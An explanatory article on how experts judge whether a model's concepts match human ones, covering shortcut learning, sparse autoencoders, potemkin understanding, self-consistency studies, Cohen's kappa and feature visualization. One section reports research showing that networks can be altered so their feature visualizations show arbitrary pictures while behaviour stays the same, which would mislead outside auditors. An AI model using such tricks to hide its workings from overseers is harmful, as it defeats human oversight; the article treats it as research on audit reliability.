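# How experts review model-generated examples to find where a model's concepts differ from human ones

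## What can a generated example reveal about a model's concept?

Experts can review generated examples to check whether a machine-learning model has learned the same category that people use. The model produces something it treats as an example of the category (a picture of a dumbbell, an altered scan, a written patient case), and the experts judge whether it belongs there. This complements the usual check, in which developers count how many test items the model gets right.

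In an early example from Google, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (*Inceptionism*, 2015) started with random noise and changed it little by little to raise an image classifier's score for a chosen class. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but also a weightlifter's muscular arm, fused to the weight as if it were part of the object. The researchers guessed that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, though they did not report checking the training photographs.

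If that guess is right, a test score could not have exposed the problem. Developers usually split one collection of photographs at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts contain the same patterns. If lifters are holding the dumbbells in the training photographs, they are holding them in the test photographs too, and a network that relies on arms does well on both. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of rule a shortcut and built a toy example. Their training images showed stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily sorted new images of the same kind. When the stars and moons appeared in other positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have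 worked on the original images, since the moons were smaller, so no test drawn from those images could show whether a network used shape, location or pixel count.

The dumbbell picture shows that an arm raises the score, but not whether the network needs the arm or whether an arm alone would be enough. Finding out would require testing photographs of dumbbells alone and arms alone. For some other classes, the accompanying object is enough by itself. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes classifiers that confidently report a hummingbird when the photograph shows only a bird feeder. Accompanying objects still matter. *SpurLens* (2025) looked for such cues in five models that handle both images and text, and the largest accuracy gap it linked to a cue for dumbbells was 12.7 percentage points, for a fitness tracker.

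### Concepts as functions

Here, a concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that accepts (1) or rejects (0) each input in a set X, such as all photographs or all short texts. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* to distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding. They give the example of a person who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. Every haiku that person writes will be wrong in the same way, so anyone who has seen two or three can predict the error in the next one.

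A concept mismatch is a systematic difference of this sort between the model's function and the experts' function. A single mislabelled photograph is only an error, whereas a model that rejects every dumbbell lying on the floor has a describable mismatch. The model may accept too much, as with the bird feeder, or too little.

Mancoridis and colleagues assume a single correct function, but in many fields qualified people disagree about borderline cases, and a model that differs from some experts on those cases has not clearly made a mistake. Researchers also can't observe the model's function directly. They infer it from what the model generates, which inputs it accepts, or what activates some part of its internals. These tests can give different results for the same model, so researchers need to specify which test they used when they make a claim about "the model's concept".

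### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Explaining the third test requires a few terms. A neural network is a stack of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. A layer with 1,000 units outputs 1,000 numbers for each input, and these are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

A feature is a unit, or a direction in the space of unit activations, whose activation researchers read as the presence of some pattern. For example, suppose there are two units and the feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8). If an input produces the activations (3, 1), the feature's activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. An input with activations (0, 1) gives 0.8, so the pattern is weaker in that input.

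Single units often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks store more patterns than they have units, using directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to untangle them. It re-expresses an activation vector x as a large number of features, few of them active at once:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

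The first line computes how active feature i is. The second rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ. Training adjusts w, d and b to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any one input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

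*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. The SAE's reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations, so the features may have missed up to 35%. Someone who reviews SAE features could therefore miss part of a concept.

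### What a reviewer may see

Reviewers meet four kinds of material, and each one probes a different part of the model.

| Material | What the reviewer looks at | What it probes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised image | A picture that a search has pushed towards the highest possible score | The peak of one class score or one feature |
| Counterfactual image | A real image beside a realistic alteration that changes the classifier's verdict | The boundary between accepting and rejecting, near that one image |
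| Written example | A case, poem or argument that a language model wrote on request | What the model tends to produce under that prompt |
| Activating inputs with a label | Texts or images that strongly excite a feature, with a short description | One internal feature, and separately the accuracy of the description |

The last row differs from the others because researchers usually select its inputs from existing ones. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, ranked texts by how strongly they activated each feature and showed examples from the top 20. It matters whether a reviewer who objects to such a display is objecting to the feature or only to its label.

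### Typical examples and extreme ones

A language model asked for a patient case returns a random sample from the range of cases it tends to write. An optimised image is the result of a search for the highest score. That image can be very different from a perfect example of the model's concept, though people easily read it as one.

The most probable outcome can be very untypical. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times, the single most probable sequence is 100 heads. But the probability of that sequence is only about 3 in 10 quadrillion, and the person tossing the coin will almost always see roughly 70 heads and 30 tails.

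Image generators behave similarly. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) presents a sampler that steers a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image by stages) towards the images it assigns the highest likelihood. The sampler produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurred images, depending on the noise level at which steering began. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never produced such images in practice. In a collection of faces, likelihood tracked how little detail an image contained, with a correlation of 97%. A reviewer who saw only the highest-likelihood images might conclude that the model represents faces as cartoons, even though its ordinary samples don't look like cartoons.

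A generated example can also look odd because of how a classifier computes its score. Imagine a network that adds a point of evidence for each metal disc it detects. It might agree with a gym owner about every photograph of a dumbbell. Its highest-scoring image would still be a wall of discs, because nothing in its training rewarded it for limiting the score when there were too many. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that their search for high-scoring images worked poorly until they required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as neighbouring pixels that resemble each other. The researchers chose that requirement, and it affects what the reviewer sees.

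The same thing happens with brains. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, optimised images to excite sites in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, running two image generators side by side. For one site, the generator that favours textures produced a brown curved surface, and the one that favours whole objects produced a bird-like creature on grass. The site fired about equally for both. The two pictures shared a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the second. A reviewer who saw only the second picture would have concluded that the site responds to birds.

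Some strange images, though, do reveal a real difference between the model's function and a person's. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments by Feather and colleagues, who made synthetic inputs whose activations at a given layer matched those of a natural image. For deep layers, the results looked like noise and people could hardly recognise them. The network treated the two inputs as equivalent, though no person would group them together. Whether this mismatch is worth fixing depends on X. The concepts may still agree if X covers only photographs that a camera could take, but they don't if an attacker can supply arbitrary pixels.

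### Correct examples can still leave most of a concept out

Suppose a disease has ten recognised subtypes. A model writes 200 patient cases, all from seven of those subtypes, and experts read and approve every case.

The experts' approval is good evidence that what the model generates is correct. With no failures in 200 random draws, the true failure rate is probably below about 1.5%. But the experts have learned nothing about the other three subtypes, because none of the examples covered them. The model may be unable to write examples of those subtypes, or it may reject real patients who have them.

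Researchers who evaluate image generators measure the two properties separately. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) defines precision as the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall as the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. In the invented case, precision is 1, and recall is 0.7 if the subtypes are equally common. When the researchers restricted a face generator to its safest outputs, precision was high and recall fell to zero.

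The tench, a kind of fish, is a similar case to the dumbbell. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) compared random samples from an older generator and a newer one. The newer model's samples were more varied and included a tench with no human holding it. Each of the older pictures could have passed as a correct tench, so only the comparison showed that pictures of the fish without a person were missing.

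Text models can give answers that resemble human ones yet miss much of the variety in what people say. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared five small and mid-sized open models with people on three open-ended tasks. When the task was to think of unusual uses for common objects, an average of 94% of the models' answers fell within the range of human answers, compared with 90% for a second group of human answers. Yet the models' answers came close to only 35% of the human ones, while the second human group reached 89%. A check of correctness alone would have rated the models above the people. More random sampling roughly doubled the models' coverage on this task, but it also put more of their answers outside the human range.

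In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write 36,000 patient cases across 18 conditions, then compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures. In the median condition, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. A clinician who read any single case would have had little reason to object to the patient's race or gender, because the distortion shows only across many cases.

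A subtype's absence from a sample is still weaker evidence than it looks. If the invented model writes a given subtype once in 200 cases on average, a batch of 200 will miss it more than a third of the time. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected over 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found that every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of each model's rhymes. Yet each model also rhymed thousands of different words somewhere in the collection, so it could do far more than it usually did.

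Reviewers have to look for subtypes that are missing from the model's examples. They can ask for each missing subtype by name, and show the model real cases of it to see whether it accepts them. They can also ask for non-examples. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) prompts models to write a clear non-example of a concept, avoiding the textbook ones. If a model offers a real case of subtype nine as a non-example, the experts have found that its concept wrongly excludes that case, which they could not have learned by approving 200 of its examples.

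### Measuring agreement

Once the model and an expert have judged the same set of inputs, the share of matching verdicts is a poor summary, because two judges who both say "yes" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and pₑ is the share that chance would produce if each judge kept the same overall rate of "yes" but the two judged independently. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Take 100 inputs with these verdicts:

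| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 60 | 20 |
| Model rejects | 5 | 15 |

The verdicts match on 60 + 15 = 75 inputs, so pₒ = 0.75. The model accepts 80% and the expert 65%, so pₑ = 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.39. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* reports that researchers generally regard a kappa of 0.6 as substantial, but that the interpretation depends on how common positive verdicts are. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the disagreement. This model accepts 20 inputs that the expert rejects and rejects only 5 that the expert accepts, so its concept is too wide more often than too narrow.

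Kappa does not work on a set that contains only generated examples. If we count all 200 invented cases as accepted by the model and the experts approve 190, both pₒ and pₑ equal 0.95 and kappa is 0, despite the 95% agreement. If the experts approve all 200, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports the same problem with real raters and a version of kappa for more than two judges. On five items, all eight raters gave identical answers throughout, and the researchers could not estimate kappa. Another item had 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.027. Kappa can provide information about a model's concept only if the set includes inputs that the model rejects.

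## Does a language model generate examples of the same concept that it defines and recognises?

A language model often generates examples that don't fit the concept it defines and recognises. Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly said that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem missing a word that had to rhyme with "out", and it filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "soft" rhymes with "out", it correctly said no. Anyone who had checked only the definition, or only the answer about the rhyme, would have concluded that the model had the concept.

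### Why a correct definition is convincing

When a student defines a haiku well, a teacher usually assumes that the student could also write one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this assumption works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways, and a handful of well-chosen questions, which they call keystones, can rule them all out.

Let f* be the correct function for a concept and F_h the set of functions that people might hold, including the mistaken ones. A set of items S is a keystone set if, for every f in F_h,

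f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⇒ f = f*

and no item can be dropped from S without breaking this.

For example, suppose people only ever hold one of three ideas about haiku: that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct one), that they have 5, 8 and 5, or that any three-line poem qualifies. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then enough to identify the people with the correct idea, because only they answer no. A model that accepts any three-line poem with 17 syllables would also pass this test, because the 5-8-5 poem has 18. But it would accept a poem with lines of 6, 6 and 5 syllables, which none of the people who passed would do.

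Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages, when a model answers every keystone question correctly but its function differs from f*. Exams written for people are valid tests of language models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. If models can also misunderstand them in other ways, a model could pass an exam without understanding the concept being tested.

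### The benchmark

The researchers measured how often this happens using 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each concept, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. They then set three kinds of task. In classification, the model said whether a case was an instance of the concept. In generation, it wrote an instance that met certain constraints. In editing, it changed or completed a case so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

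The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the definition was correct, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing.

These three numbers are on different scales. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random gets half of the classification items wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". The 0.55 therefore stands for about 27.5% wrong answers. They did not double the other two rates, because random guessing has no comparable success rate when the task is to write something. So the models did worse at generating examples than at recognising them, although the headline numbers suggest the opposite. (A copy of the conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the rates it lists for the seven models average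 0.55.)

Failure rates also differ widely between fields, which the averages don't show. The table below gives the share of failures for each field, averaged over the seven models, without the doubling.

| Field | Who or what supplied the correct answers | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | The researchers | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | Economics PhD students for classification, a computer program for the rest | 21% | 71% | 42% |
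| Psychological biases | Psychologists hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models recognised most examples correctly but usually failed to produce correct ones. With the biases, they were better at producing examples than at recognising them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the extreme case, since the psychologists accepted every example of a bias that it wrote, but it got about 31% of the classification items on biases wrong. It wrote at most 11 such examples, though, so its true failure rate at producing them could still be over 20%.

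Part of the pattern probably comes from the tasks. A game theory prompt might require a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with all numbers different and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A model can have the correct concept of Pareto optimality and still get the table wrong. The literary prompts combined a theme, a formal rule and a required word, such as "gravity", so a good analogy could presumably fail because it lacked dialogue. The generation rate reflects both wrong concepts and failures to meet several constraints at once, and the published totals do not separate them.

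The overall editing rate is mostly a game theory number, since 630 of the 791 graded edits came from that field.

### Objections to the grading

The most detailed published criticism is a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*. It mainly argues that even for people, giving a correct definition doesn't show understanding, because students often memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. The post also objects that the researchers tested no human comparison group, and that the bias items were strange because they came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

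Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate two of these points. They concede that a real keystone set may need more than a definition, and they simulated a test in which the model must also classify several examples correctly to pass. They then measured how often a model that passed would get all ten further questions right. In the conference version, this share rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added questions. The standard is demanding, since a model with 95% accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. But the results show that a few correct answers on top of a correct definition are still weak evidence that a model will get the next ten right.

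The paper responds to the worry that people might fail the tasks too with a collection of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make. In one, GPT-4o states that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, and then can't name a length that would form a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Each example is persuasive, but the examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate the human error rate. Giving the same items to people who had defined the concepts correctly would have measured that rate.

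I think the critic is right about the missing comparison, but it matters less for expert review than for the claim about exams.

A reviewer who reads a model's correct definition of a concept learns little about the examples the model will write, whether or not people have the same gap between their definitions and their examples.

The results on the Reddit items are less trustworthy. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the researchers kept the majority verdict. If two said yes and one said no, a model that agreed with the third was marked wrong, even though the experts' concept is unsettled in that case. The doubling is also less justified here. In the other two fields, half of the classification items were true instances, so guessing gives 50%, but a model that always answers "no" could do better than that on posts taken from a forum. For the literary techniques,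 the researchers designed the test and also graded the definitions, poems and edits themselves.

The post also argues that doubling the rates makes them look worse than they are, and halves them to undo this. But it mistakenly halves the generation and editing rates too, which were not doubled, and gets 0.20 for each. GPT-4o's rate on literary generation was 0.25 on 12 examples, or 3 failures, so halving it would imply an impossible 1.5 failures.

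*CORE* (2025) reports a similar gap in mathematics. After a model failed an exercise, researchers asked it to describe the concept behind the exercise, and most of the descriptions were accurate and complete. Because they asked only after failures, the result doesn't show how often a model that defines a concept correctly fails an exercise on it, but it does show that the gap also occurs outside poems and Reddit posts.

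All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their failure rates may not apply to current models.

### Asking the model to judge its own examples

A model that fails to use a concept correctly might have a slightly wrong idea of it that it applies consistently, like a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Or it might apply different ideas on different occasions. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an instance of the concept.

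Generator-evaluator agreement, the share of cases in which the second answer matches the first request, averaged about 89%. The researchers double the disagreement rate, as before, and report it as an "incoherence" of 0.22. The disagreement rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments of its own examples matched the requests no more often than chance.

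High agreement did not mean that the examples were good. On game theory, Qwen2-VL disagreed with itself only about 3% of the time, while the checking program rejected every constrained example it wrote. The two tests used different prompts, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a reviewer who relied on the model's judgments of its own examples would have been badly misled.

The researchers built a second automatic test on the same idea. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, and kept those that a model answered correctly. The model then wrote five related questions for each, answered them, and graded its answers in a separate query. It also wrote a version of each answer with a subtle error and graded that. The researchers counted a failure whenever the grade differed from what it should have been. On average, about 31% of the grades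 were failures, which the researchers doubled to get a rate of 0.62.

They describe this as a lower bound on the model's mistakes, because it doesn't count wrong answers that the model accepts. When the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection is a mistake. In one of their examples, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they are third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

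The argument works for mistakes in general, but it is less convincing for misunderstandings of a concept. The grading prompt told the model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was completely correct, so a slip in arithmetic was enough for a rejection. In the other half of the test, the model may have failed to insert a real error. If so, it was right to accept the answer, but this was still scored as a failure. Also, the bound is 31%, because 0.62 is a rescaled number and not a proportion.

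The LessWrong post also reports that models trained to reason were far more consistent about their own examples than comparable models, yet did no better on the second test. DeepSeek-R1 had an incoherence of 0.04, against 0.13 for its relative DeepSeek-V3, but its rate on the second test was 0.50, against 0.38. The post doesn't explain this. It may be because the first test calls for a quick verdict on a short example, while the second calls for strict grading of a whole chain of reasoning, where a model that checks more carefully will find more to reject.

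### The consistency dilemma

Many automated systems depend on models checking their own work. For instance, a program may use the same model to write training examples and throw out the bad ones. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Marina Mancoridis and Zoë Hitzig tested whether self-consistent models are more reliable.

They ran 12 kinds of test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts from five benchmarks. In each test, the model had to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether its output had that property. In some tests, it had to give an example or a non-example of a concept. In others, it had to write a correct answer with faulty reasoning, or rewrite an exam question so that "none of the above" became correct.

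Because the tests differ in how easy they are to pass by luck, the researchers corrected each agreement rate for chance:

C = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p is the observed agreement and p₀ is the agreement expected from guessing, such as 1/2 for a yes-or-no verdict. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but p₀ depends on the test's format, not on how often the model answers yes. A model that always answers yes can therefore score well on any test where yes is the consistent answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

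The models accepted their own valid examples 94% of the time. Agreement on non-examples was 83%, but only 28% for Mistral Large. When the researchers asked for a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, the models later recognised the reasoning as incomplete only 46% of the time. GPT-4o, the least consistent model in the 2025 study, came close to perfect agreement on several tests involving examples. Agreement evidently depends a good deal on the concepts and prompts, so one test can't show how consistent a model is in general.

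The researchers then compared consistency with medical errors, using 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in conversations with patients. In one case, a patient's seizures had increased from about one a month to one or two a week, and the model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow". The physicians said the patient needed to speak to the neurologist that same day or go to an emergency department.

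For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, such as triage or epilepsy, Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated the share Y of the relevant mistakes that the model repeated. They related it to the model's accuracy A on medical exam questions and its self-agreement C:

logit(E[Y]) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C

The logit of a share y is log(y / (1 − y)), so β₂ describes how the odds of repeating a mistake change with self-agreement. The estimate was 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more mistakes. An increase from the lower to the upper quartile of self-agreement, a difference of 0.28, multiplies the odds by about 1.37. If the share of repeated mistakes were 30% at the lower quartile, it would be about 37% at the upper one.

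The certainty of this result depends on which similarities the calculation allows for. The 440 combinations of model and concept come from only about nine models, and combinations that share a model are not independent. The p-value is below one in a million if the calculation allows only for similarities between combinations that share a concept, but it rises to 0.036 if the calculation also allows for similarities between those that share a model. Even 0.036 may be too low, because this method tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few groups.

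The result also depends heavily on one of the 12 tests, which asks for incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. This test may partly measure thoroughness. A model that includes the important steps even when told to leave one out will later judge its reasoning complete, and the test will score it as inconsistent. The same habit would help it avoid medical mistakes, many of which are omitted warnings.

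When the researchers compared each model only with itself, the link disappeared, with the coefficient falling to 0.147 (p = 0.66). So a model's self-agreement on epilepsy, for example, doesn't usefully indicate whether epilepsy is one of its weak spots. Noise may explain some of this, since the typical combination rested on the equivalent of fewer than two mistakes. Either way, a hospital couldn't use these scores to decide which concepts its experts should review first.

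The study undermines the assumption that a self-consistent model is safe. It does not show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous, because the study is observational and something else about the more consistent models may explain their errors.

### What self-checking can replace

A model that checks its examples better could agree with itself less. Suppose a model writes 100 patient cases, of which experts would accept 80. The model then reviews them, and accepts 76 of the 80 good cases and 16 of the 20 bad ones, so it agrees with itself 92% of the time. If it discards the cases it rejected, 76 of the remaining 92 are good, which raises the share of good cases only from 80% to 83%.

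A stricter model might accept the same 76 good cases but only 4 of the bad ones. Its agreement would be lower, at 80%, but 95% of the cases it kept would be good. Agreement alone can't show whether the examples are good or the model is reviewing them poorly. Someone has to know which cases are good, and for a specialised concept that means asking experts about at least a sample.

Self-checking can still save experts some work. When a model rejects its own example, either the example is wrong, the rejection is wrong, or the case is borderline, and all three are worth an expert's attention. Models can check thousands of examples this way at little cost. But experts also need to review some of the examples the model accepted, because if it applies a mistaken concept consistently, the mistake will show up only in those.

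### Faults that no single example shows

Both experts and models can also approve every example individually but miss a fault in the collection as a whole. In 2024, Zack and colleagues reported in the *Lancet Digital Health* that patient vignettes (short written cases) produced by GPT-4 exaggerated demographic stereotypes. They found this by comparing the patients' demographics with the real prevalence of each disease. The problem persisted in newer models. The overrepresentation of Black patients that Docking and colleagues measured in 2026 came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

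A model that checks its own cases one at a time will miss this fault, as would a clinician who checked them that way. The benchmark of Mancoridis and colleagues could not have detected it either, because the benchmark collected only one generated example per model for each concept.

A reviewer can find a large distortion with few cases. Suppose 30% of real patients with a disease belong to a certain group, but 60% of the patients a model writes about do. In 20 cases, an accurate model would average 6 patients from that group, and this one would average 12. A reviewer who flags any model with 10 or more would catch the distorted model about 87% of the time and wrongly flag an accurate one less than 5% of the time. Smaller distortions are much harder to find. If the model's share were 40%, the reviewer would need around 170 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

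Counting one attribute at a time can also miss absent combinations. Imagine that half of the real patients are women and half are over 60, with every combination equally common. A model that writes only about younger women and older men, in equal numbers, matches both totals but never produces an older woman.

A computer can do the counting, but experts are more useful for deciding what to count and what to compare the totals with. If the cases are meant to represent real patients, published prevalence is the obvious standard. A medical school might instead want more unusual presentations than occur among real patients, so that its students learn to recognise them.

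## Does an image optimised to activate a feature show what the feature responds to?

An optimised image activates a feature strongly, but it can be a poor guide to what activates the feature in ordinary photographs. The search method itself produces part of what appears in the image, and even a perfect search finds only the image that activates the feature most. Such images are most useful for suggesting ideas about a feature, which researchers can then test on other images.

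### How feature visualization works

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, while the training images stay the same. Feature visualization does the reverse. The weights stay fixed, and an algorithm adjusts the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wrote the goal as

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

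Here a(x) is the chosen unit's activation for image x, and argmax means the image with the highest activation. The constraint fixes the overall size of the pixel values, because otherwise the search could often raise the activation just by making every value larger.

The search starts from random pixels. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the activation would change as each pixel gets brighter. It then adjusts the pixels slightly along the gradient to raise the activation, and rescales their values so that the image has the permitted norm, ρ. For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, with 0 as mid-grey, and the unit computes a = x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (1, −1), so each step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. With ρ = 1, the search ends at about (0.71, −0.71), which correctly shows that the unit responds to a contrast between the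 two pixels.

Erhan and colleagues optimised images to activate individual units in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images. For each unit, they started from nine random images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Each pattern mainly activated the unit it was optimised for. The researchers suggested that such a pattern could be a good first approximation of what a unit does.

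The plain method works badly on larger networks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that it produces images full of noise and fine repeating patterns, which activate the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognisable. They don't fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip positions in the image, which puts checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

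Researchers therefore add a regulariser, often as a penalty R(x) that is large for images that look unnatural in some chosen respect:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

### What the method adds to the picture

A penalty can change which image the search returns. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 for fine stripes and 8 for a soft blur, and the penalty for roughness is 5 for the stripes and 1 for the blur. Without the penalty, the search returns the stripes. With λ = 1, the stripes score 5 and the blur scores 7, so the search returns the blur. A reviewer couldn't tell from that image that stripes activate the feature more.

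Each common regulariser has its own side effects:

| Regulariser | What it does | What it may add or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Hides real edges and fine textures |
| Random shifts, rotations and rescaling | Favours patterns that still excite the feature after small changes | Hides sensitivity to exact position or size |
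| Diversity term | Pushes several images of one feature to differ | Can add unrelated details, such as eyes |
| Realistic starting image | Begins the search from a plausible picture instead of noise | Can leave parts of the starting picture in place |
| Learned prior | Keeps the search close to images that a trained generator would produce | Can add objects that the generator tends to draw together |

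*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still lists some of these problems, including the loss of real edges and the difficulty of separating the generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

The starting image can affect what the optimised image shows. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised features inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Without a realistic starting picture, their search collapsed into noise on every feature they used for tuning. They made the starting pictures by amplifying the feature while the generator drew an image. For one SAE feature, the search produced clear human figures at two stages of generation. At a third stage, it produced plain images that resembled the starting picture, so a reviewer who saw only those would have learned little about the feature.

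Olah and colleagues describe a trade-off between weak and strong regularisers. Weakly regularised images are less connected to how the network works in practice, but they can separate what activates a feature from what merely appears alongside it. Strongly regularised images are more realistic, but they can include those accompanying objects again. The arm in the 2015 dumbbell pictures probably didn't come from the regulariser, since a rule about neighbouring pixels is unlikely to produce an arm. A modern learned prior might well add one if the generator had been trained on photographs of people lifting weights.

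### Networks with misleading visualizations

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change the image it produces for a unit without changing how the unit behaves on relevant images.

A standard image classifier can be altered to change its optimised images with little or no effect on its accuracy. In one altered network, optimising images for the object-class units produced arbitrary pictures, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, optimising an image for any of the 512 units in a layer produced almost the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

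This matters most when a model's supplier has a reason to hide something. Geirhos and colleagues advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on feature visualizations of models they did not train. They also warn that a determined developer can manipulate which real photographs activate a unit most, so adding real examples does not fully solve the problem.

They concede that such manipulation may rarely be realistic. A team reviewing its own network has little reason to suspect a deliberate trick. For that team, the experiment shows only that the image optimised to activate a feature can differ from what the feature responds to on ordinary inputs.

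### Ordinary networks process optimised images differently

The researchers also tested whether the same separation occurs in an unaltered Inception-V1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. They reasoned that if a "cat" visualization explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do.

They took ten random classes, made ten visualizations for each, and measured how similarly two images excited the units of each layer, using a rank correlation r. They then put the results on a common scale:

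s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.3, and a cat visualization and a cat photograph at 0.32, then s is 0.1.

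Through about the first two thirds of the layers, s was close to 0. In those layers, the "cat" images produced activations about as similar to those from photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Optimised images are unusual inputs, but ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues tested two other photograph collections, one of which contains no classes that the network had learned. Photographs of the same class in those collections still had much more similar activations than the visualizations did, except in the last few layers. The visualizations may, however, be unfamiliar in a more extreme way than these photographs.

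A score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the visualization is faulty. Photographs of cats often also share sofas, lawns and lighting, and an image that showed only what causes the "cat" score would leave those out. But this can hardly explain why the visualizations were no closer to cats than to pizzas in the middle layers, where researchers expect to find units for parts of objects.

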